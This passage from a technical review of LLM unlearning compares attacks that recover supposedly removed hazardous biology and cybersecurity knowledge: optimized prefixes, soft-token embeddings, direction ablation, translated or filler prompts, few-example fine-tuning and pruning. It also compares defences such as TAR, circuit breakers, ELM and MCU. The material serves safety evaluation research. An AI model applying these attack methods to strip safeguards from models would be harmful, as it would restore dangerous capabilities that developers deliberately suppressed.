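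The result for Llama-3-8B is harder to interpret because RMU damaged the model's general abilities. Its MMLU accuracy fell by 20 points, and its accuracy on harmless questions close to the hazardous topics fell from 100% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The RMU version for cybersecurity was damaged more, with an MMLU score of 23.0%, so its nearly unchanged score under attack (26.6% before and 26.5% after) shows only that it could no longer answer questions of any kind. General damage does not fully explain the biology result, however, because SimNPO reduced MMLU accuracy even further, to 37.1%, and a prefix still raised that model's biology score to 60.1%.

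Some versions of NPO have also withstood the prefix attack. Fan and colleagues found that the attack reversed much of the unlearning in an ordinary NPO model but none of it in two variants whose training makes unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. At least one of these variants probably still contained the knowledge. Fine-tuning it on 60 forget-set examples raised its biology accuracy from 26% to 55%, and so few examples are unlikely to have taught it that much biology.

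### Simple prompts

Someone without the weights cannot run these searches but can still reword a question or put other text in front of it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that such changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. The largest increase was on cybersecurity questions, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than random guessing. The starting accuracy was so low because they counted every reply without a valid answer letter as wrong.

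The same scoring makes RMU look more vulnerable to these prompts than it was. Translating the biology questions into Hindi raised the released Zephyr-7B model's accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. The gain came from the model answering more questions with a letter, while the share of those answers that were correct fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. When researchers compare letter probabilities instead, the same weights score about 30% without an attack.

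Answer format does not explain every gain. Doshi and Stickland also tested LLMU, an earlier unlearning method based on gradient ascent. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, translation raised the LLMU-trained model's biology accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4%, well above the guessing rate.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried simple prompts on eight unlearning methods, including rewriting questions as poems or conversations and putting irrelevant text before them. They scored both written answers and letter probabilities to separate format from knowledge. RMU and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, resisted these prompts, but ELM did not. Meaningless Hindi filler raised the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%, while English and Latin filler raised it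 to only about 40%. Hindi filler also added 18 to 25 points on three other models unlearned with ELM. The researchers suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression, but they did not test this.

For RMU, only 37% of replies to the unaltered questions began with a valid letter, and 39% of those were correct. In the other replies, the most probable answer letter was correct about 25% of the time, the same as guessing. So the gibberish was not simply hiding an answer that the model had already computed. More likely, the noise affected only some questions.

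The TAR model also did worse on a short version of MMLU, and Jang and colleagues note that its resistance may come partly from a general loss of ability. The same applies to three of the other methods that resisted the attack.

### What a failed search shows

The ELM results show that a gradient-guided search can miss more effective inputs. An unoptimized prefix of Hindi filler brought the ELM version of Zephyr-7B to 57.3%, while the optimized prefix that Diamant and colleagues found for an ELM version of the same model reached 49.3%. In their own tests, an escalating conversation reached 54.1%, and a few ordinary biology questions with their answers reached 55.8%.

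RMU provides an even clearer comparison because several groups attacked the same released weights for Zephyr-7B. The model's biology accuracy depended on the attack:

| Attack on the released RMU weights | WMDP-Bio after (%) |
|---|---|
| Best simple prompt, Jang and colleagues | 34.2 |
| Optimized prefix, Diamant and colleagues | 36.4 |
| Optimized prefix, Łucki and colleagues | 53.9 |
| Direction ablation, Łucki and colleagues | 64.7 |

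The ablation result shows that RMU left more of the knowledge in the model than the first two results suggested. From those two results alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that RMU had removed nearly all of it.

The released RMU model can therefore serve as a control for the search, because it still had the knowledge. The search in the 2026 paper recovered only 14% of that model's lost accuracy, so its 7% recovery from the RMU version of Llama-3-8B is weak evidence that this version had lost the knowledge. In the informal project, ablation recovered 57% from a different RMU version, based on the related Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

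A failed search is some evidence that the knowledge is hard to recover with a prefix. If a careful search cannot find a working prefix, a customer of a hosted model will probably struggle to find one too. The failure is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge if the same search succeeds on another model that has a similar barrier and has been shown to still hold the knowledge.

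## Whether the attack recovered the answer or supplied it

Keeping the weights fixed prevents an attack from training the answer into the model, but the input can still supply it. If someone writes "The Danube runs through Vienna" above a question about Vienna's river, a model can answer correctly even if it never learned the fact, so the correct answer isn't evidence that the weights store it. An optimized input could supply an answer in the same way, and nobody would notice, because people can't read a list of vectors or a string of apparently random tokens.

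### Soft tokens that produce any text

Chen and colleagues measured how serious this problem is for embedding attacks. They used the attack to audit unlearning, reasoning that if unlearning works, forcing a model to produce the forgotten text should take more effort afterwards than before. They measured effort as the number of vectors they had to add after the question.

They ran the audit on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with two chat models. Some versions had never trained on TOFU, some had learned it, and others had learned it and then unlearned part of it by one of seven methods. The table gives the average number of vectors per answer:

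| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No two versions of a model differed significantly. Models that had never been trained on material about the authors produced the answers about as easily as models that had, so the audit could not detect what a model had learned. When the researchers let the optimization run longer, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

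The researchers then dropped the question and used the vectors alone to make the model produce strings of random characters, which no training set would contain. One vector could produce a string of 150 characters, and ten could produce more than 400. Each character was drawn from a set of 94, so a string of 150 carries 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 980 bits, all of which must have come from the vector. The researchers stopped at 400 characters for lack of computing power, so that length is not an upper limit.

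Chen and colleagues conclude that soft token attacks are too powerful for auditing unlearning. Their experiments support this only for attacks that optimize for the answer itself and use separate vectors for each question. In their Harry Potter test, Schwinn and colleagues used targets that stopped before the answer. They also tested universal vectors on unseen questions, so the random strings don't explain either set of results.

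### How much text one vector can hold

A vector of $d$ numbers stored at $b$ bits each holds at most $db$ bits. A token from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ needs up to $\log_2|\mathcal{V}|$ bits, so the number of tokens $L$ that one vector can specify has the limit

$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has room for about 1,930 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this capacity a frozen model can use. They fitted one input vector to each text and counted the text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly.

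With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books. It did equally well on fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, so familiarity with the text made no difference. It reproduced up to 792 tokens of random words, which it can't predict from its knowledge of language. The length it could reproduce grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

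By their measure, one vector reduced this model's uncertainty about a book passage by about 4,900 bits. The complete answer key to WMDP-Bio needs only 2,546 bits, two for each of its 1,273 four-option questions. But reciting a stored text in order is easier than finding the right entry for whichever question comes up, and a frozen model may not be able to use a vector as an answer key.

### What a prefix can make a frozen model do

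In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that a transformer can use a vector as an answer key if someone designs its weights for the purpose. In their construction, each number in the vector encodes the answer to a different possible question. They add that real transformers do not behave like this.

In an ordinary model, a prefix has much less control. Attention at each position takes a weighted average of information from the tokens there and before it. Let $\mathbf{t}_i$ be the result at position $i$ without a prefix. If a prefix vector $\mathbf{s}$ attracts a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, the result becomes

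$$\mathbf{t}_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,\mathbf{t}_i + \alpha_i W_V\,\mathbf{s}$$

where the matrix $W_V$ belongs to the frozen model. The prefix dilutes the original result and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. If a position attends twice as much to "Vienna" as to "river", it will still do so with any prefix in place.

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers to test this in practice. One model learned to sort numbers in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but an optimized prefix achieved 0%. Another model had learned four tasks without any indication of which one to perform, and a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix combined two learned tasks into a new one with 93% accuracy but reached only 1% on a counting task that required a new skill. They conclude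 that prefixes can elicit or combine skills from training but may not create new ones. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. Their Bayesian account of prompting implies some limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

These limits are less strict in a deep model. The equation describes one attention layer, and a prefix that shifts that layer's output can change what the next layer attends to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reported experiments in which prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in large language models. The analysis by Petrov and colleagues also need not apply to vectors placed after the question, as Chen's team placed theirs. Petrov's team later proved that a prefix can make a transformer with suitable weights approximate any function from sequences to sequences.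 As *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out, the proof does not show that optimization can find such prefixes.

The distinction between skills and facts matters more for hazardous knowledge. A short prefix probably can't teach a model to reason about virology if the model has never learned to. But every capable model can already repeat a fact from its input, so a prefix could still supply a few facts.

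### Flaws in published tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that published attacks can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked. One attack they question is the optimized prefix that raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 53.9%. They estimate that specifying the answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,430 bits and that the prefix could hold about 1,500 bits, so it might have contained the answers.

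The estimate shows only that the prefix had room for the answer key. The search used six questions, whose correct options amount to 12 bits. It had no access to the other answers, so it could not have copied them into the prefix. The prefix could still have supplied something more general, such as a better way of choosing among options.

Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimize a prefix on that copy. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret the gain as injected knowledge, but the prefix could equally have helped the model use biology it already knew, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the prefix added 14 points to a model that had undergone no unlearning,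 so a gain of that size is not in itself evidence that an attack has reversed unlearning.

A second flaw emerged when the team fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Accuracy on the unseen authors rose significantly, even though facts about one invented person reveal nothing about another. The questions must therefore contain patterns that help a model guess, perhaps in how the correct options are worded.

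Models also needed fewer examples to regain accuracy when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, either multiple-choice questions or full papers. An evaluator who guesses the format wrong may therefore overestimate how hard the knowledge is to recover.

The last flaw is in the scoring. The usual method compares the probabilities of four letters. An alternative compares the texts of the four options, using the average log probability per token:

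$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in option $a$. After fine-tuning attacks, unlearned models regained the original accuracy by letter but not by text, and the gap was widest for NPO. For the optimized prefix, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the researchers judged the text that the model generated, a score that the prefix had hardly improved.

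Changing the task could even reverse a method's measured effect. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added string that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success if the string was short enough. When the model chose among four letters, RMU and NPO both made success slightly less common than in the original model. When it wrote out the answer, RMU still reduced the success rate, but NPO tended to increase it.

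They recommend that researchers limit and disclose how much information an attack can inject, and report results in several answer formats. Their experiments cover only a few unlearning methods, so they show that the flaws exist but not how much these flaws distort any particular published result.

### Four controls

One precaution is to choose a target that does not contain the answer, so that the optimization cannot write the answer into the input. The attack may still make the model answer confidently when it would otherwise have declined, and some of the model's guesses will be right.

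Testing on unseen questions rules out answers stored in the input, but not tricks that work on any question. The Phi-1.5 experiment used fine-tuning rather than an optimized input, but such an input might lead the model to exploit the same regularities in the wording, and the model would then also score well on new questions.

To measure those tricks, researchers can run the same attack on a model that never learned the material. Whatever that model gains did not come from knowledge of the subject. A rough estimate of what the attack recovered is then

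$$\Delta = \left(A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{unlearned}} - \left(A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{never learned}}$$

If an attack raised an unlearned model's score from 30% to 54%, and that of a model never trained on the hazardous material from 27% to 35%, then 8 of the unlearned model's 24 points of improvement would not require recovered knowledge. The other 16 could reflect recovery. This subtraction assumes that the attack helps both models equally apart from any recovery, which may not be true.

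The control model has to lack the unlearned knowledge but be competent otherwise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) fitted prefixes to a GPT-2 model with random weights, and the prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common answer. That shows how little a prefix can do by itself, but a random network can't process English, so it can't use a hint either. Chen's team had a much better control, an ordinary chat model that had never been trained on TOFU. For hazardous biology, the equivalent is a model trained on data with that material filtered out.

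Free-text answers guard against tricks that work only on multiple-choice questions. But they can also mislead, because a judge may accept fluent nonsense, and a model that writes gibberish may still have the knowledge.

### How the three attacks fare

Direction ablation has the least opportunity to supply answers, because each direction comes from averaging over many texts, with no fitting to correct answers, and ablation removes the same direction whatever the question. It therefore can't add a component for "Danube" to one question and one for "Rhine" to another. If the model can tell the two rivers apart afterwards, the difference must come from its own computation. The amount of data isn't what protects it, since the ablated directions across all layers contain more numbers than a single soft token does.

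RMU's full recovery of biology accuracy under ablation is therefore hard to explain unless the knowledge was still in the weights, especially since most of the recovery did not require the original model. The main gap in the evidence is free text, because the RMU models' explanations in the 2026 project on Llama-3-8B-Instruct often failed to support the correct option.

For embedding attacks, the strength of the evidence depends on the experiment's design. Schwinn's Harry Potter test used all four controls except a model not trained on the books. The tampering study's attacks on WMDP were universal and were tested on unseen questions, so the main alternative explanation is general tricks like those O'Brien and colleagues suspected.

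The evidence on whether the optimized prefix recovered the answers or supplied them is mixed. The prefix worked on unseen questions, but the free-text result was poor, and no one has reported running the same search on a version of Zephyr-7B that never learned the biology. Much of the prefix's gain on RMU probably came from recovered knowledge, because ablation independently shows that the knowledge was still in the model.

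### What a single answer misses

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from one wrong answer that the knowledge is gone. Most tests of written answers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose an unlearned model, asked which river runs through Vienna, gives "Rhine" a 40% probability and "Danube" 30%. It will answer "Rhine" every time and score zero, even though a model that knew nothing might give "Danube" only 5%.

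Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore sample many replies and score the most revealing one:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$, with 1 for a reply that reveals the answer and 0 for one that doesn't. To estimate this reliably, they generate $n$ replies, count the $c$ that reveal the answer, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ replies includes at least one of them:

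$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They suggest that sampling exposes so much because unlearning may suppress only the first word of an answer, and the rest follows with high confidence once the model happens to produce that word.

On TOFU they also had a model retrained without the forget set, which is the control that most studies lack. These are the percentages of questions for which at least one reply contained the answer:

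| Version of Llama-3.2-1B | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO (a later variant) | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE (the paper's own method) | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues present NPO's rise from 20.6% to 74.5% as a failure to forget. Most of the rise would have happened anyway, since the retrained model gave the right answer at least once for 62.2% of the questions, though it had never seen the authors they asked about. Similarly, a question about a news article asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and a model retrained without the article gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 replies.

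Comparing scores with the retrained model's helps separate knowledge from luck. With one reply, NPO scores 3.7 points above the retrained model and the fully trained model scores 11.9 points above it, so NPO kept about 31% of the advantage gained from training on the authors. With 128 replies, it kept 47%. NPO left some knowledge in the model, but much less than one would infer from its 74.5% score.

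RULE repeatedly samples the model's replies during training and unlearns the ones that leak. Its 4.1% is far below what a model that didn't know the answers would get. A model that avoids the right answer so consistently probably still encodes which answer to avoid, and someone with a list of plausible answers might notice which one never appears.

On WMDP-Bio, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B became more likely to produce the correct option at least once as the number of samples grew. This alone is weak evidence, because random guessing among four options would produce the correct one at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. Automated scoring of free-text answers also showed more leakage from RMU with repeated sampling, though almost none when sampling was close to greedy. There was no retrained model for comparison.

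The NPO version leaked nothing in either test. It wrote gibberish, and when the researchers offered an option for not knowing the answer, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. Pal (2025) warns in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning because it ignores the text a model generates, but this model's generated text also suggested that unlearning had worked. Other NPO versions of Zephyr-7B also scored near chance, then regained a substantial part of their biology accuracy under ablation or with an optimized prefix. Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge that an attacker with the weights could recover.

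## Unlearning methods built to resist recovery

Most researchers who try to make unlearning harder to undo focus on relearning attacks, in which an attacker briefly fine-tunes the model. A defence against these attacks does not necessarily stop an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged, and few researchers have tested the newer methods against both kinds of attack.

### How little training is needed

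Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. Ten retain-set examples raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6%, a recovery of 92%, and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. A thousand examples fully restored all three versions.

The ten examples described as unrelated to the knowledge being tested are not arbitrary texts. The biology retain set consists of general biology papers and excludes the forget-set papers and topics that match the test questions.

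The same team also tried pruning, which deletes weights. They scored each weight's importance on hazardous text and to general ability, then deleted the weights that mattered only for the hazardous text. This should destroy hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model, but it restored some in the unlearned models, presumably because many of the deleted weights were suppressing it. The deleted weights made up 0.9% of all weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.

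These are the biology accuracies after each attack, in per cent:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Direction ablation | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Against RMU, ablation recovered slightly more knowledge than either kind of brief fine-tuning, so an attacker gained nothing by changing the weights. Against NPO and DPO, fine-tuning recovered more. The NPO model's accuracy rose more after training on ten examples without hazardous material than on five with it, which suggests that the training mostly reactivated knowledge the model already had.

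Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on public medical articles led it to give information about biological weapons, and fine-tuning another on general facts about the Harry Potter books led it to recite passages from them.

### Why training on other facts is good evidence

Accuracy rose by 32 points after training on ten general biology papers. Those papers cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions on topics they don't cover, so the training most likely changed whether the model uses information it already contained. If the papers had been hazardous ones, the model could have learned the answers from them.

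Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this reasoning into a test. They begin with a definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $Y$ be the correct answer. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year was correct:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

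Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

They estimate this with an attack, because nobody can calculate it for a real model. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the birth years of invented people, and split them into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The developer unlearns both groups. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Knowing one invented person's birth year doesn't help anyone guess another's, so any accuracy regained on $V$ must come from information left in the weights.

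Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama-3-8B, using three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and one that trains the model on wrong answers. Besides birth years, they used dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. They considered only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to retain. After training on $T$, all of these models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on $V$.

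That figure divides the attacked model's accuracy by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Unlike a recovery fraction, it does not subtract the starting score. If the original model scores 65%, a model that scores 25% by guessing has a ratio of 38%. A model that rises from 30% to 57% has a ratio of 88%, although its recovery fraction is 27/35, or 77%. Most of the knowledge came back on either measure.

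They also tested a model that had never learned the birth years, a control that many unlearning studies lack. Training it on some of the birth years brought its accuracy on the others to 31.2% at best, a little above guessing. So the attack improves accuracy very little when the model never had the knowledge.

Unlearning can fail even when it doesn't have to protect general ability. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge about dates.

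In a further experiment, they trained birth years into the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some people's birth years and not others'. Accuracy on the concealed birth years fell from 98% to 32%, and accuracy on the rest fell to 72%. The attack raised accuracy on the concealed ones to 92%, so it can succeed even when a model hides individual facts selectively.

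It could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others. A low score after the attack is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. This matters for the methods below, whose main evidence of robustness is a low score after fine-tuning.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Latent adversarial training includes an attack in the training itself. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) applied it to harmful behaviours that survive ordinary safety training. At every step, an inner search looks for the change to the activations that best revives the unwanted behaviour. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change:

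$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta\left(h_\theta(x) + \boldsymbol{\delta}\right)\right)\right]$$

The attacker's change is $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and $\varepsilon$ limits its length. The activation at the attacked layer is $h_\theta(x)$, the later layers are $g_\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the unwanted behaviour returns.

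This defence targets an attacker who edits activations more directly than the others in this section do. Direction ablation is one such edit, since it adds $-(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}$ to the activation, but the added vector may be too large for the defence to handle. In the earlier toy example, with $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\mathbf{h}$ = (2, 6), ablation adds a vector of length 6. A model trained with $\varepsilon$ = 2 was never trained on so large a change, so its response is hard to predict from its training.

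TAR simulates fine-tuning instead. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) adapted it from meta-learning, in which a model trains for how well it will do after further training. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{hazard}}\left(a(\theta)\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$. A high $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hazard}}$ means that the attacked model still does badly on hazardous material, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term protects general ability. The method looks for weights from which a short course of fine-tuning leads nowhere useful.

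The simulated attacks cannot cover everything a real attacker might try. Łucki and colleagues note that TAR prevents some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. TAR resisted the simple prompts that Jang and colleagues tried, but its objective does not address edited activations or optimized inputs.

The tampering study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct tested methods including TAR, RMU combined with latent adversarial training, ELM and a form of circuit breakers against both fine-tuning and fixed-weight attacks. Every method failed against at least one attack. Łucki and colleagues describe the attacks as off-the-shelf, so the results don't show how well each method would withstand an attack designed for it.

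### Changing the representation or the answer

Circuit breakers come from safety training. Zou and colleagues (2024) developed them to interrupt a model's computation when it starts to produce something harmful. The training rotates the activations on harmful text until they are perpendicular to their original values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max\left(0, \cos\left(h_\theta(x), h_{\text{orig}}(x)\right)\right)\right]$$

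In the toy model, "Danube" originally had the vector (1, 2). The loss is zero if training changes this vector to (−2, 1), because 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. The loss is also zero if the new vector points away from the original.

Unlike RMU, circuit breakers do not set a common target for the model's representations, so the representations of different texts may move in different directions, leaving an attacker no single direction to remove. Łucki and colleagues consider this approach more promising than injecting random noise, but they did not test it.

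A closely related method also moves the activations a long way, but it has done badly against fine-tuning. MLP Breaking, from Sondej and Yang (2025), applies nearly the same loss to the outputs of the model's MLPs. When Xiao and colleagues ran a version of the $T$ and $V$ test on Llama-3.1-8B, biology accuracy under MLP Breaking rose from 29.9% to 58.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original model. The unlearning had also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than six points.

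ELM works on the output. It compares how likely the model finds a continuation when told to write as a novice with how likely it finds the same continuation when told to write as an expert, and shifts its normal probabilities accordingly:

$$p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{novice})}{p(y \mid x, \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift. Training the model towards this target teaches it to answer like someone unfamiliar with the subject, so it should still write fluently where a model trained with RMU produces gibberish.

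ELM is fairly clearly vulnerable to fixed-weight attacks, since both optimized prefixes and Hindi filler restored much of the biology accuracy it had removed. The prefixes worked even though Diamant and colleagues had not adapted their search to ELM. Unlearning with ELM had also lowered their two models' MMLU scores by about six points each.

### Making the change slow to reverse

Xiao and colleagues built a defence on their finding that unlearning mainly changes the dominant principal components of the activations, which fine-tuning quickly restores. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along component $k$ is

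$$\text{share}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $n$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time fine-tuning has undone 99% of the change along the dominant component, it has undone less than 5% along the minor one.

The formula also implies that 100 times as many steps would undo both. The researchers argue that this wouldn't work in practice, because minor components mostly reflect details of individual texts. Updates from different texts would cancel out, and training on related facts would never rebuild these components.

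Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from each activation before computing the unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{P}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_{K-1}$ are the leading principal components. This is direction ablation again, but here the defender performs it during training. Changes along these dominant directions no longer reduce the loss, so training has to make changes along other directions.

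They combined MCU with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), a technique by Sondej and Yang that filters dominant components out of each weight update. They compared it with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights and which Fan and colleagues used to strengthen NPO. Here are the biology results:

| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (%) | WMDP-Bio before attack (%) | WMDP-Bio after attack (%) |
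|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| NPO | 51.9 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| NPO + SAM | 53.4 | 29.2 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

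The last version's score stayed near chance after the attack, and it lost less than a point on MMLU, by far the best combination of the two results in the table. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the score after the attack from 58.8% to 29.7%. Adding MCU lowered it by another 3.3 points, but MCU hardly helped without CIR. On cybersecurity, using SAM in place of MCU gave a lower score after the attack, 28.5% against 31.6%. The paper nevertheless concludes that SAM offers only limited improvements.

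Differences of a few points mean little here because the scores after the attack come from only about 29 questions, the 20% of the 144-question cleaned biology set that was held back from the attacker. The forget set consisted of short sentences restating the facts behind the benchmark's own questions. A developer would need to know in advance which facts to remove, and that is an easier task than working from a collection of papers to remove a field of knowledge.

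Xiao and colleagues tried an attack adapted to methods that change activations, in which the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations on $T$ match the original model's. Under this attack, the MCU version reached 28.0% on biology and 28.7% on cybersecurity. They describe this attacker as strictly stronger than one who uses ordinary fine-tuning, but the attack recovered less on cybersecurity than ordinary fine-tuning had, so a better adapted attack may exist.

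They tested only fine-tuning and left attacks that leave the weights unchanged to future work. Ablating a single direction might well fail against MLP Breaking, because the method adds no common vector to subtract. It is unknown whether ablating several directions or optimizing the input would succeed.

### Choosing which weights to change

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned image classifiers relearned more easily when their weights were close to the original ones. They proposed pushing the weights further away during unlearning. An attacker should then need more training to undo the unlearning.

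Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object in *Distance Is Not Enough* that random damage also moves the weights a long way, so a broken model can look robust to anyone who measures only distance. They argue that robustness depends on which weights change.

Their reasoning starts from how fine-tuning updates a weight. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $j$ of a layer to its output $i$. The gradient for that weight contains the input as a factor:

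$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input and $g_i$ measures how the loss responds to the output. If an input is active on river texts but silent on mountain texts, training on mountain texts gives a gradient of zero and leaves the weight as it is. An edit to that weight survives. The same reasoning may explain why general biology papers can undo RMU, if its edit lies in weights that those papers also use.

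Chen and colleagues therefore rank each weight by its relative importance for the forget set:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r} + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure the input's typical strength on the forget and retain sets, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.5 whose input averages 4 on river texts and 1 on mountain texts scores about 2. If the averages are swapped, it scores about 0.125. The method, Forget–Retain Pruning, sets high-scoring weights to zero and can penalize weights that matter for the retain set.

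They also used the idea to build a score that predicts robustness without running an attack. The score is based on whether an edit falls on weights important to the forget set and avoids those important to the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models trained on TOFU, the score's rank correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Excluding the models made by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

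The TOFU experiments used a model retrained without the forget set as a comparison. Llama-3.2-1B models were scored from 0 to 1 on how much of a forgotten answer they could reproduce. Fine-tuning on both forget and retain data raised RMU's score from 0.105 to 0.742. The pruned model's score rose only from 0.055 to 0.104, close to the retrained model's 0.071. But before this attack, the pruned model scored 0.384 on general usefulness, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model.

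The result on hazardous knowledge is less encouraging. Pruning lowered the cybersecurity accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 58.3% to 42.9%, but it also reduced general ability, lowering MMLU accuracy by 12 points, from 78.8% to 66.8%. The forgetting was stable, since cybersecurity accuracy was still only 41.7% after fine-tuning on the retain set. However, the model kept about half of its original advantage over guessing.

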